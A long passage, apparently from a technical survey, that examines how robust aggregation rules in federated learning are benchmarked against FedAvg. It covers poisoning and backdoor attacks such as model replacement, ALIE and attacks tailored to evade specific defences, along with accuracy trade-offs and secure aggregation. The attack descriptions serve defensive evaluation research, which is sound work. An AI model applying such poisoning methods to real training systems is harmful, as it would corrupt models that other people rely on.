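Let $A_0$ be FedAvg's accuracy without an attack and $A_1$ its accuracy under attack, and let $R_0$ and $R_1$ be the same for the new rule. Three differences answer three separate questions:

- The attack impact, $A_0 - A_1$, is the harm the attack does to plain averaging.
- The robustness gained, $R_1 - A_1$, is the new rule's lead over FedAvg under attack.
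- The accuracy given up, $A_0 - R_0$, is the price of the new rule when every client is honest.

Some papers instead emphasise how far the new rule's own accuracy falls, $R_0 - R_1$. This can mislead, because a rule that starts low has less to lose. The four quantities are related by

$$R_1 - A_1 = (A_0 - A_1) - (A_0 - R_0) - (R_0 - R_1)$$

so the gain is what remains of the attack impact after subtracting the rule's price and the damage it still suffers.

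The table shows results from Malkani's benchmark of hospital data, using skin images from six centres, when the largest centre is honest, absent or malicious. The results are in balanced accuracy, which counts every diagnosis equally however rare it is, and the last column averages over several attacks.

| Rule | All honest | Largest centre absent | Largest centre malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, equal weights | 49.6% | 39.0% | 30.5% |
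| FedAvg, example weights | 54.8% | 38.9% | 21.3% |
| Trimmed mean, no weights | 46.5% | 37.4% | 35.1% |

Compared with equally weighted FedAvg, the trimmed mean is 4.6 points better under attack and 3.1 points worse without one. Of the 19.1-point attack impact, 10.6 points come from losing the largest centre's honest data, which no aggregation rule can restore, and the other 8.5 come from the false updates.

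Combining the two differences into one score requires knowing how likely an attack is. If a point of accuracy matters equally with and without an attack, the trimmed mean is the better choice here only if the probability of such an attack exceeds $3.1/(3.1+4.6)$, or about 40%.

The same benchmark shows why the drop in a rule's own score is a poor measure of robustness. On heart-disease data from four hospitals, centred clipping lost 8.4 points when one hospital attacked, while equally weighted FedAvg lost 6.6. Centred clipping still finished slightly ahead, at 65.0% against 64.3%, because it had started 2.5 points higher. The median and the trimmed mean finished at 64.4%, about the same as FedAvg.

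### A benchmark with 2,040 settings

Researchers who propose a new aggregation rule usually test a few attacks and a few rules, in settings they chose themselves. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *SoK*, a systematisation of earlier work. Eight of the attacks were untargeted, and the other seven planted backdoors or caused particular misclassifications.

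They divided the data in two ways. In one, all clients had similar data. In the other, each client's mix of classes was drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α = 0.5, where a smaller α makes clients differ more. They ran every experiment with both FedSGD and an algorithm they call FedOpt, in which clients train for several local epochs. Since they set FedOpt's server learning rate to 1 and weighted all clients equally, it amounts to FedAvg with equal weights. All clients took part in every round.

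The table shows selected averages over both splits and both algorithms. High accuracy and low attack success are good.

| Rule | Accuracy under untargeted attacks, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 | Success of targeted attacks, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
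| RFA | 59.5% | 66.8% | 62.5% | 51.7% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Bulyan | 56.4% | 63.0% | 27.8% | 11.3% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |

Without an attack, accuracy averaged over all the rules was 95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10. Plain averaging clearly failed under attack, but it still beat five rules with proofs of robustness in untargeted attacks on MNIST: the trimmed mean, RFA, Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan. With uneven data and several local epochs, it reached 56.5%, while those five reached between 44.9% and 48.8%. On CIFAR-10, all five beat plain averaging by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

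A rule's performance against untargeted attacks is a poor predictor of its performance against targeted ones, and vice versa. Norm clipping was among the best defences against untargeted attacks on MNIST but hardly reduced the success of targeted ones. Krum was weak against untargeted attacks and strong against targeted ones. FLTrust did best against untargeted attacks on both datasets, but it had a clean dataset at the server, which averaging and most other rules don't use.

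### Backdoors in BackFed

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) focuses on backdoors and attackers who can't choose when they take part. In its main tests, an attacker controls 10% of the clients. Each round, the server randomly selects 10 of 100 clients on CIFAR-10 and 30 of 3,550 on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters divided by writer. The attack starts after the model has converged and lasts 300 rounds. Attack success is averaged over the last 30 rounds.

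The first two result columns below are for attacks in which the attackers add a fixed pattern of pixels to their training images. In the third, the attackers take part in only one round and scale up their updates, as in model replacement. The last column shows the accuracy of a model trained from scratch under each rule without attackers, apparently on CIFAR-10.

| Rule | Attack over many rounds, CIFAR-10 | Same, FEMNIST | Attack in one round, CIFAR-10 | Attack-free accuracy |
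|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2% | 65.2% | 99.4% | 74.8% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 66.9% | 0.0% | 73.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 85.6% | 0.8% | 70.8% |
| RFA | 81.0% | 99.4% | 23.3% | 68.9% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 0.2% | 75.8% | 68.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 59.5% | 26.4% | 49.8% | 54.1% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 98.3% | 100.0% | 10.2% |

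FedAvg failed almost completely against the single-round scaled attack, as expected from the algebra of model replacement. It also failed on text. When attackers used model replacement on Reddit posts and on tweets, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 95% even 200 rounds after the attack ended.

However, FedAvg resisted the fixed pattern better than the trimmed mean, RFA and FoolsGold did on both datasets against unscaled updates sent over many rounds. These updates differ only slightly from honest ones, so a robust rule has little to remove.

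Some of FedAvg's apparent resistance may come from a low server learning rate, which makes the global model change slowly. Dao and colleagues set the rate to 0.1 for every defence that uses one, and they show that a low rate slows an attack on FedAvg but makes the backdoor last longer. The CIFAR-10 results fit that pattern, with the backdoor lasting 263 rounds after the attack ended under FedAvg, compared with 70 under RFA, 20 under the trimmed mean and six under the median.

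The attack tests start from a model that FedAvg has already trained, and each defence then gets a warm-up period of 300 rounds on CIFAR-10. The last column matters because a rule can do well in such a test even if it can't train a model by itself. The robust learning rate, which reverses the server's step for parameters on which too few clients agree, looks excellent against backdoors but reached only 27.9% accuracy on its own.

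The two benchmarks give conflicting results for FLAME. Zhang and colleagues rank it among the best defences, but in BackFed the fixed pattern succeeded 84.2% of the time under FLAME on CIFAR-10 and 58.2% under FedAvg. FLAME's filter caught only 11.5% of the malicious updates there, and in rounds without attackers it discarded 39.3% of the honest ones. A filter that removes honest updates and keeps malicious ones increases the attackers' share of the average. The benchmarks differ in too many ways to identify one cause of the conflict, but one difference is that every client took part in every round in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark and not in BackFed.

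### Different algorithms under one name

"FedAvg" can refer to averages with different weights in different papers. *Resilient Federated Chain* cites the original algorithm but defines FedAvg as the unweighted mean of the updates. Dao and colleagues also use equal weights, to guard against false dataset sizes, and note that other backdoor papers weight updates by number of examples.

The choice of weights for the FedAvg baseline can change the conclusion about a robust method. In Malkani's skin data, the trimmed mean's gain over FedAvg under attack is 4.6 points when FedAvg uses equal weights and 13.8 points when it uses example weights. The accuracy given up also rises, from 3.1 to 8.3 points. The trimmed mean is the same in both comparisons, but FedAvg does much worse under attack with example weights because the malicious centre holds more than half of the images.

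The number of local steps also affects the baseline's results. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that about 40% used FedSGD. In an earlier MNIST experiment with FedSGD, an attack during 2,000 rounds of training had lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. When Khan and colleagues used FedAvg with well-chosen settings instead, accuracy reached 98% in 50 rounds without the attack and 96% with it. They attribute the difference to faster training, which leaves attackers less time. A defence tested only with FedSGD may therefore get credit for fixing a problem that several local epochs would largely have removed.

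Training for several local epochs can make targeted attacks more or less successful. When clients had similar data, Zhang and colleagues found that several local epochs raised attack success against the plain average from 77.7% to 90.9% on MNIST but lowered it from 72.2% to 41.6% on CIFAR-10. The two algorithms they compared also used different numbers of clients, so local training may not explain the whole difference.

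A badly trained baseline can also make comparisons misleading. Malkani first reproduced published FedAvg results on the hospital data and found the standard settings unsuitable for comparing aggregation rules. On the heart data, FedAvg was still improving when training stopped after 15 rounds, so another rule could look better just because it learned faster. On the cancer data, the standard learning rate made half of the FedAvg runs without attacks collapse. Malkani therefore lowered that learning rate and trained the models until their accuracy levelled off, which took 106 rounds on the heart data.

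### Too many attackers, too often

Attackers make up 20% of the clients in many experiments. *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026) tests shares from 20% to 70%. The upper end is well above the share at which any aggregation rule can guarantee robustness from the updates alone.

Its results also show why researchers are tempted to test with a high share of attackers. With 20–30% attackers, FedAvg, FoolsGold and the geometric median all exceeded 98% accuracy on MNIST, so the defences had no harm to prevent. The methods differed only with more attackers, and the defences didn't always do better. At 40%, FedAvg reached 92.9%, compared with about 94% for FoolsGold and 88% for the geometric median. At 45–50%, FedAvg fell to 81.2%, FoolsGold to below 77% and the geometric median to 70.9%.

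When the clients are phones, even 20% of them is a very large number. Khan and colleagues tested a language model on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, where 20% of the clients would be more than 60,000 people. Malicious clients seriously damaged plain averaging at 20%, but had hardly any effect below 5% and none below 2%. The server passed the average to Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each parameter, so these results may not hold for plain FedAvg.

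Many experiments also let attackers take part in any round they choose. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the server picked ten of 100 clients at random, an attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four malicious clients into a round. A particular client would have only a one in 100,000 chance of being picked for five given rounds in a row.

Results for the distributed backdoor attack depend heavily on this assumption. The attack splits a trigger into parts, and each attacker trains on one part. In the original tests, all attackers took part in the same rounds, and the attack outperformed one that used a single fixed pattern. When Dao and colleagues selected clients at random, the distributed attack did worse than the fixed pattern under FedAvg on CIFAR-10, succeeding 37.8% of the time compared with 58.2%. It almost never succeeded on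 FEMNIST.

Chen and colleagues tested published attacks with realistic participation and with clients that differed in their data, hardware and connections. Several attacks that had looked consistently strong became unstable, worked only on some datasets, or visibly reduced ordinary accuracy. They conclude that idealised tests often overstate the risk of poisoning. Such tests make the undefended case look worse than it would in practice and exaggerate how much robustness a defence adds.

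### Defences that know the number of attackers

*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* proposes a rule that, like Krum and the trimmed mean, needs an estimate of the number of Byzantine clients. In an experiment, unlike in a real system, the researcher knows the true number and can give it to the rule.

BackFed includes a version of Multi-Krum that receives the exact number of malicious clients selected in each round and discards that many updates. It was the best detector on CIFAR-10, where 83% of the updates it discarded under the fixed-pattern attack were malicious. It never discarded an honest update in rounds without attackers, but only because the number it received was zero. Even with this information, it did poorly on FEMNIST, where only 26.3% of the updates it discarded were malicious.

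Malkani instead configured each rule for one attacker even when all hospitals were honest, as a real server would have to. On the skin data, Multi-Krum left out the same honest centre throughout training and reached 48.0% accuracy, compared with 49.6% for equally weighted FedAvg.

### Attacks that suit one rule

A rule's measured robustness depends heavily on which attacks the researchers try. In one setting in the paper on truncated-quadratic loss, RFA's accuracy ranged from 96.7% when attackers mislabelled their data to 9.2% under the worst of six attacks. The trimmed mean's worst result was 33.6%, but its average over the six attacks was 79.8%, almost the same as RFA's 79.5%. The averages hide the difference between the worst results, which matters because a real attacker would choose the attack that works best.

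A fair comparison also needs attacks designed against each rule. The attack by Fang and colleagues tailors its updates to get past a particular rule. Zhang and colleagues report using the version for Krum, and they attribute the attack's strength partly to its ability to evade Krum. In such a comparison, the other rules are tested against an attack designed for Krum.

Khan and colleagues found that about 40% of the papers they surveyed used simple attacks, such as random noise or wrong labels. They designed a new attack against FLDetector, a defence that predicts each client's next update from earlier ones and removes clients that deviate too much. The attackers kept their updates close to the predicted ones, and FLDetector caught none of them on FEMNIST.

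Even a strong attack can be harmless with the wrong settings. "A Little Is Enough" (ALIE), the 2019 attack by Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, moves each parameter $z$ standard deviations away from the honest average. With $n$ clients, $f$ of them malicious, the original formula is

$$z = \Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{n-\lfloor n/2+1\rfloor}{n-f}\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With 24 attackers among 50 clients, $z$ is 1.43. With ten attackers it is 0.25, and with five only 0.08, so the attackers send almost exactly the honest average. In Malkani's experiments with one attacker among four or six hospitals, the formula gave no deviation at all. Malkani excluded those runs from the averages, since counting them as attacks would have made every rule look more robust.

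With $z$ fixed at 1 instead, ALIE was still the mildest attack on the heart data on average, and it barely affected the worst-served honest hospital under equally weighted FedAvg. Under the median, a robust rule, that hospital's accuracy fell by 9.5 points, leaving its patients worse off than under plain averaging.

The formula also assumes that honest clients have similar data. The workshop paper *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) recalibrated ALIE and another older attack, inner product manipulation, which sends the honest average with its direction reversed. Adjusting the attacks for the larger differences between non-IID clients made them much stronger. They often did more harm than Min-Max and Min-Sum, newer attacks that search for the largest deviation within the spread of the honest updates. A defence that withstood ALIE with its original settings may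 therefore have been tested only against a weak version of it.

Programming errors can also distort results. Dao and colleagues found that the published code for A3FL, an attack that optimises its trigger during training, allowed pixel values that no real image could have. When they corrected the error, the attack became much less effective.

### Data that are too easy or too uniform

About 30% of the papers in Khan and colleagues' survey tested their defences only on MNIST. When 20% of clients were attackers and each client trained for several local epochs, the trimmed mean lost less than 1% accuracy on MNIST but up to 50% on CIFAR-10. Success on MNIST may therefore be due more to the ease of the dataset than to the strength of the defence.

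About half of the papers used IID data, which makes false updates easier to spot. Some splits that look non-IID have a similar weakness. One common method sorts clients into groups, each with a favoured class, so clients within a group have nearly identical data. Khan and colleagues compared this method with a Dirichlet split on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. At the most uneven settings, the trimmed mean had similar accuracy on both splits without an attack, 84% with the grouped split and 86% with the Dirichlet split. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 75% with the grouped split and 59% with the Dirichlet split.

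### What a comparison should report

To compare a new rule with FedAvg, a reader needs at least the accuracy of both, each with and without attackers, from the same training loop. If the attackers replace honest clients, another run without those clients shows how much accuracy is lost because their data is missing. The reader also needs repeated runs with different random seeds, because many of the differences are only a few percentage points.

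For backdoors, the paper should also give the trigger's success rate on an unpoisoned model, which isn't always close to zero. In BackFed, an optimised trigger worked on the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before the attackers had sent any poisoned updates. That part of the attack's success doesn't come from the aggregation rule. Chen and colleagues also recommend reporting how stable an attack's success is over time and how much the attack reduces ordinary accuracy, since the final round alone can be misleading.

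A paper that uses FedAvg as a baseline should state the aggregation weights, local epochs, clients per round, server learning rate and number of rounds, and how the researchers tuned them. If the proposed aggregation rule ignores dataset sizes, the paper should compare it with FedAvg under both equal weights and weights proportional to client dataset size.

The paper should report what share of all clients are attackers and how many attackers take part in each round, and it should include small shares. If the defence needs to know the number of attackers, the paper should also report results for when that number is wrong, including when there are no attackers.

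Khan and colleagues recommend testing with the strongest published attacks and with new ones designed against the proposed defence. Results should be reported separately for each attack, so that readers can find each rule's worst case. They also recommend reporting accuracy for individual clients and classes. Only 4% of the surveyed papers reported it for individual clients. An overall average would not have revealed the hospital that lost 9.5 points under the median.

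## What is lost when the average is replaced

A robust aggregation rule can remove the influence of a minority of clients even when every client is honest. Suppose one parameter of a keyboard model controls the choice between the spellings "color" and "colour". Seven phones in Texas send an update of 0 for it, and three phones in Yorkshire send 1. The average is 0.3, but the median, the geometric median, Krum and a trimmed mean that cuts three values at each end all give 0, so the Yorkshire phones have no effect on this parameter. Many of these rules also require access to individual updates, which secure aggregation would hide.

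### Accuracy when nobody attacks

Any rule robust against three Byzantine clients out of ten has to return 0 here, because the seven phones in Texas might be the only honest ones. Their updates have no variance, so the definition of $(f,\kappa)$-robustness allows no error. But if all ten phones are honest, the right answer is 0.3. The squared error is then 0.09, which is 3/7 of the variance of the ten updates (0.21).

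Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, proved a general version of this. Let $\hat f$ be the number of Byzantine clients that a rule $A$ can tolerate, and suppose that all $n$ clients are in fact honest, with average update $\bar x$. Then there are always updates for which

$$\|A(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x\|^2 \ge \frac{\hat f}{n-\hat f}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i-\bar x\|^2$$

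With ten clients, the factor in front is 0.11 for a rule that tolerates one Byzantine client, 0.43 for three and 0.67 for four. The trimmed mean never does worse than this bound, so no rule with the same tolerance has a better worst case. The median's tolerance can't be adjusted. With ten clients, its factor is always 0.67 because it always tolerates four Byzantine clients. The geometric median's factor is 1.

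The worst case occurs only when the updates are skewed, such as seven 0s and three 1s. The nine honest updates in the earlier example, which range from 0.6 to 1.4, are symmetric around 1, so the median and the trimmed mean both equal the average, which is exactly 1.

More training doesn't correct the error when the updates are skewed the same way every round. If each Texas phone has the loss $w^2$ and each Yorkshire phone has the loss $(w-1)^2$, FedAvg settles at $w = 0.3$, where the average loss is 0.21. Under a rule that tolerates three Byzantine clients, the model goes to $w = 0$ and stays there, with an average loss of 0.30, because the rule drops the Yorkshire phones' updates, which would increase $w$, in every round.

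Yang and colleagues also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 without any attackers. On very uneven data, plain averaging reached about 89% accuracy. Multi-Krum, set to tolerate seven Byzantine clients, reached about 40%, and the trimmed mean with the same setting reached 10%, which is chance level. Nearest-neighbour mixing raised the trimmed mean's accuracy to about 86% at best, with the mixing step set for only one Byzantine client.

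NJU MCG's *ICML 2025 Accepted Papers* (2025), a news page from the Nanjing University department where the three work, uses these results to recommend that the server apply a robust rule for most of the training, so that a faulty machine can't ruin the run. The server would then switch to plain averaging near the end if all machines seem healthy. This makes sense in a data centre but is riskier with phones, because model replacement is most precise, and backdoors last longest, when training has nearly finished.

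### How much accuracy the rules lose in practice

Shejwalkar and colleagues compared attack-free accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and non-IID data:

| Rule | Accuracy | Loss compared with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 86.6% | – |
| Norm clipping | 86.6% | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% | 0 |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% | 0.4 points |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 84.6% | 2.0 points |
| Coordinate-wise median | 84.2% | 2.4 points |
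| Bulyan | 81.1% | 5.5 points |
| Krum | 46.9% | 39.7 points |

Krum does badly because it uses only one client's update per round. Multi-Krum, which averages many, loses almost nothing. A rule that uses only the sign of each entry and takes a majority vote did even worse than Krum, at 35.1%. Shejwalkar and colleagues regard losses like Krum's and Bulyan's as an obstacle to using these rules in production.

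The size of the loss depends heavily on the experiment. In BackFed, Krum lost only 6.6 points compared with FedAvg and the median lost 20.7, whereas in the table Krum lost more than the median. A trimmed mean can cause no loss if it cuts few values out of many, but it can ruin the model if it cuts nearly all of them, as Yang and colleagues found.

### Guessing the number of attackers

The server has to choose $\hat f$ without knowing the true number of Byzantine clients, $f$. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, worked out what a wrong guess costs. If the server guesses too high, the rule's robustness coefficient against the $f$ clients actually present is at least

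$$\kappa \ge \frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}$$

With ten clients, one of them Byzantine, the bound is 0.125 if the server is configured to tolerate exactly one Byzantine client, and 0.8 if it is configured to tolerate four as a precaution. Setting $f=0$ gives the bound of Yang and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues proved a similar bound for training with any number of local steps. On some problems, the squared gradient of the honest clients' loss levels off at or above this fraction times $G^2$, the bound on the variance of their gradients. They also showed that Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing has a coefficient at most 84 times the lower bound. The theory therefore describes how the error grows with $\hat f$, but the factor of 84 leaves its size very uncertain.

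Underestimating $f$ can be much worse. Suppose two of the ten clients in the earlier example send −59 and the other eight send 0.6 to 1.3. A trimmed mean that cuts one value at each end leaves one −59 and returns −6.6. If it cuts two values at each end, it returns 0.85, close to the honest clients' average of 0.95. Chen and colleagues proved that underestimating $f$ can make training diverge from any starting point and with any fixed learning rate.

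The test of the trimmed mean used CIFAR-10 and 16 clients, each holding 3,125 images. Any attackers sent random noise. The "very uneven" data come from a Dirichlet split with $\alpha = 0.1$, and the "nearly even" data from one with $\alpha = 10$.

| Values cut at each end | No attackers, very uneven | No attackers, nearly even | Four attackers, very uneven | Four attackers, nearly even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
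| 0 (average) | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 62.3% | 79.5% | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 53.0% | 79.6% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

On nearly even data, the server should clearly err toward overestimating the number of attackers. Cutting seven values at each end loses 2.4 points when nobody attacks, while cutting three when there are four attackers scores 50 points lower than cutting four. On very uneven data, however, cutting seven loses 22.2 points when nobody attacks.

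By the calculation used earlier for the skin images, trimming four values is better than averaging once the probability of four attackers exceeds about 3% on nearly even data, or about 28% on very uneven data. These thresholds are probably too low for more skilful attackers. A trimmed mean easily removes noise, but a subtler attack would harm the trimmed mean more and might harm the average less.

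Oddly, the trimmed mean that cuts four values did better in the table on very uneven data with four attackers (54.6%) than with none (48.5%). The likely reason is that the attackers' noise supplied many of the extreme values, so the rule cut fewer values from honest clients than it did without attackers, when every value it cut came from an honest client.

### Losses when all clients have similar data

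The two medians and Krum can miss the optimum even when all clients are honest and draw their examples from the same source. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that averaging converges on some simple convex problems where these three rules do not, no matter how many clients take part.

The median of the gradients can differ from their mean when the noise is skewed or falls into clusters. For example, a random number $x \ge 1$ with probability density $3/x^4$ has a mean of 1.5, because a few large values raise it, but a median of only 1.26. A server that takes the median of a million such numbers still gets about 1.26.

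Karimireddy and colleagues also trained on an unbalanced version of MNIST, in which half of the images belonged to one class, a quarter to a second, and so on. Gradients from the same class resemble each other, so the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum kept selecting gradients from the two largest classes. As a result, the model learned only those two of the ten classes. Overall accuracy would partly hide this, since those two classes make up three quarters of the data.

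Larger batches reduce the problem, because a gradient computed on many images mixes the classes. Karimireddy and colleagues think the rules may be good enough for standard image recognition with large batches. They advise caution with small batches, unbalanced datasets and language tasks. A keyboard model trained on phones is likely to involve all three.

### Honest outliers look like attackers

Larger batches don't help the phones in Yorkshire, because their owners will write "colour" however many messages the phones process. The server receives seven 0s and three 1s. It should return 0.3 if the three phones that sent 1s are honest, and 0 if they belong to an attacker. The ten numbers are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two.

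Suppose seven clients send 0 and three send 1, and the server can't tell whether the three are honest. The correct average is 0.3 if they are honest and 0 if they are malicious. Norm clipping with a limit of 0.5 turns each 1 into 0.5 and gives an average of 0.15, which is off by 0.15 in either case. A rule that meets the strict definition of robustness returns 0, which excludes the minority's contribution and is off by 0.3 if they are honest.

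Momentum doesn't let the server tell the Yorkshire phones from a patient attacker either, because both send 1 in every round. The server needs other information, such as trusted examples of British spelling.

The minority can recover some of what it loses through personalisation, in which each client trains the finished model further on its own data. A phone in Yorkshire, for example, could then learn the spelling "colour". Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that personalisation can't repair a badly corrupted shared model, so it complements a robust rule but doesn't replace it.

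### Limits that apply to every algorithm

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020), turned the argument about indistinguishable cases into a lower bound. If a fraction $f/n$ of the clients is Byzantine and the honest clients' gradients have a variance of up to $G^2$, every algorithm has a remaining error of at least the order of

$$\frac{f}{n}\,G^2$$

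on some problem. Neither a cleverer aggregation rule nor longer training can remove it.

This bound assumes that the variance of the honest gradients stays below the same limit for every possible model. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, showed that this assumption fails even for simple linear regression. If one client's gradient is $w$ and another's is always 0, their variance is $w^2/4$, which exceeds any fixed limit when $w$ is large enough.

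Allouah and colleagues therefore let the variance grow with the gradient of the honest clients' average loss $\ell$. With $S$ for the group of honest clients, they assume

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|\nabla F_i(w)-\nabla\ell(w)\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\|\nabla\ell(w)\|^2$$

In the regression example, the average gradient is $w/2$ and its square is also $w^2/4$, so the condition holds with $G=0$ and $B^2=1$.

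Under this assumption with $G>0$, they proved that an algorithm can guarantee a bounded error on strongly convex problems only if

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

The highest tolerable share of Byzantine clients is therefore one half only when $B=0$. It falls to a third when $B^2=1$ and to a quarter when $B^2=2$. Below the limit, the loss of the trained model exceeds the minimum by at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2$$

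on some problem, where $\mu$ again measures how steeply the loss curves. With two Byzantine clients out of ten, the middle fraction is 0.33 for $B=0$ and 1 for $B^2=2$, so the unavoidable error triples.

The proof shows why attackers can succeed without being half of the clients. Suppose three of ten clients have a steep loss with its minimum at some distant model $z$, three have an equally steep loss with its minimum at 0, and the remaining four have an almost flat loss, also with its minimum at 0. Either group of three might be Byzantine. The other four clients are honest, but their loss barely changes from one model to another, so the three honest clients with a steep loss determine the best model. It lies near $z$ if the first group is honest and at 0 if the second group is. The server can't tell which group is honest, and $z$ can be arbitrarily far away if the flat losses are flat enough.

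Allouah and colleagues saw this kind of effect on MNIST. Ten honest clients each held images of a single digit, and one to nine attackers sent gradients with the sign reversed. The server combined nearest-neighbour mixing with the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median. All four combinations failed once there were four attackers, which made more than a quarter of the clients Byzantine. Even nine attackers would have been below the classical limit of one half.

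The paper also proves that gradient descent with a good enough robust rule matches the lower bound up to a constant, so the bound can't be much higher. In its guarantee, training speed shrinks by a factor of $1-\kappa B^2$. Training was also slower in its experiments, but whether every robust algorithm must slow down is an open question.

A server can't easily check whether it is below the limit, because $G$ and $B$ depend on the honest clients' gradients and the server doesn't know which clients are honest. Allouah and colleagues could only approximate the two values even in their own experiment on MNIST.

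### The conflict with secure aggregation

Under secure aggregation, each FedAvg client submits $n_k\Delta_k$ and $n_k$, and the server divides the sum of the $n_k\Delta_k$ by the sum of the $n_k$. The server can't compute Krum or the median from these sums. To run either rule in the ordinary way, it has to see each client's update, and Suliman and Leith needed that access to recover typed words.

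Cryptographic protocols can compute any rule on hidden inputs, but *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) explains that sorting and comparing encrypted numbers is notoriously resource-intensive. Most attempts to combine robustness with secrecy therefore replace comparisons with sums.

The geometric median can be computed with secure aggregation, since each pass of Weiszfeld's method needs only sums. If $z$ is the server's current estimate, client $k$ computes the weight $b_k = p_k/\|\Delta_k-z\|$ and submits $b_k\Delta_k$ and $b_k$. The server divides the sum of the $b_k\Delta_k$ by the sum of the $b_k$ to get its next estimate. Three passes take three secure sums per round instead of the one that averaging needs, and phones have to stay connected throughout.

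But a Byzantine client can submit any vector in place of $b_k\Delta_k$, so the lemma of Blanchard and colleagues applies almost unchanged. The method can still help against data poisoning, because clients with poisoned data follow the prescribed procedure.

### Proofs that an update is short

With norm clipping, the server also needs only the sum of the updates if each client clips its own, and Karimireddy and colleagues describe their centred clipping as compatible with secure aggregation. But the server then needs proof that each client has clipped its update.

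A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A client could use one to show that the squares of its update's entries add up to at most $T^2$, while keeping the entries hidden. The client has to prove this about the same vector it submits to secure aggregation, since otherwise it could prove the bound for one vector and submit another.

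The proof takes more work for larger models because it has to cover every entry of the update. Proving that each entry lies within a fixed range is simpler than proving a limit on the update's length, but it gives a weaker guarantee. The small network of McMahan and colleagues has 1,663,370 parameters, so if every entry may be as large as $c$, the update can have a length of about $1{,}290c$. To keep the length below 1, the server would have to limit each entry to less than 0.0008, which could distort honest updates with a few large entries.

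Even a perfect proof gives the server only the protection of norm clipping, so a backdoor that fits within the limit still gets through.

### Sums over small groups

A server can also divide the clients into groups, run secure aggregation within each group, and apply a robust rule to the group averages. This resembles bucketing, except that the server never sees the updates inside a group.

Group size determines both privacy and robustness. With 100 clients in groups of ten, each update is hidden among ten, but five attackers in five different groups corrupt half of the averages, and no aggregation rule can guarantee robustness. With groups of two, the same five attackers corrupt at most 10% of the averages. But each honest update is averaged with only one other, and if that other comes from an attacker who works with the server, the server can recover the honest update.

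### Finding the median by counting

Giskard, the protocol of Touat and colleagues, finds an approximate coordinate-wise median without sorting. It works without a central server and asks the participants a series of yes-or-no questions about each parameter. To find the median of the ten updates in the earlier example between −2 and 2, it would proceed as follows:

1. It counts how many values are at most 0. Only −59 is, so the median must be higher.
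2. It counts how many are at most 1, the midpoint of the remaining range. Six are, which is more than half, so the median is at most 1.
3. It continues with 0.5, 0.75 and so on, halving the range each time, and closes in on 1.0, the sixth of the ten values.

Each count is a sum of 0s and 1s, so the client with −59 adds 1 to the count, as it would with −2. But the protocol has to check that every answer is 0 or 1. Otherwise a Byzantine client could answer −1,000 and control the count as it could control an average. Giskard replaces invalid answers with 0.

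Small committees of participants do the counting. Each participant splits its answer into shares and gives one to each committee member, so a few dishonest members learn nothing from their shares. The committees form a tree that combines the counts, and the size of each committee grows only with the logarithm of the number of participants. Touat and colleagues tested the protocol with up to one million participants. The participant with the heaviest load communicated almost a thousand times less than under the closest competing method.

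Giskard still needs far more work than a single secure sum. Searching a range of width 4 to a precision of 0.01 takes nine counts for each parameter, and each count must wait for the previous result. The protocol tolerates fewer than a quarter of the participants being Byzantine, whereas a median computed without hiding the updates tolerates almost half. It also assumes that the attacker chooses which participants to corrupt before the protocol starts, and that messages arrive within a known time, which is a poor assumption for phones that often go offline.

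Touat and colleagues report that Giskard performs as well as other robust rules. But Giskard shares the median's weakness, so it would give the three phones in Yorkshire no more influence than an ordinary median would.

### Adding noise for privacy

Secure aggregation doesn't limit what the sum reveals about a client, so systems such as Gboard's also add noise for differential privacy. If each client adds noise to its update before sending it, the server can run any robust rule on the noisy updates without special cryptography.

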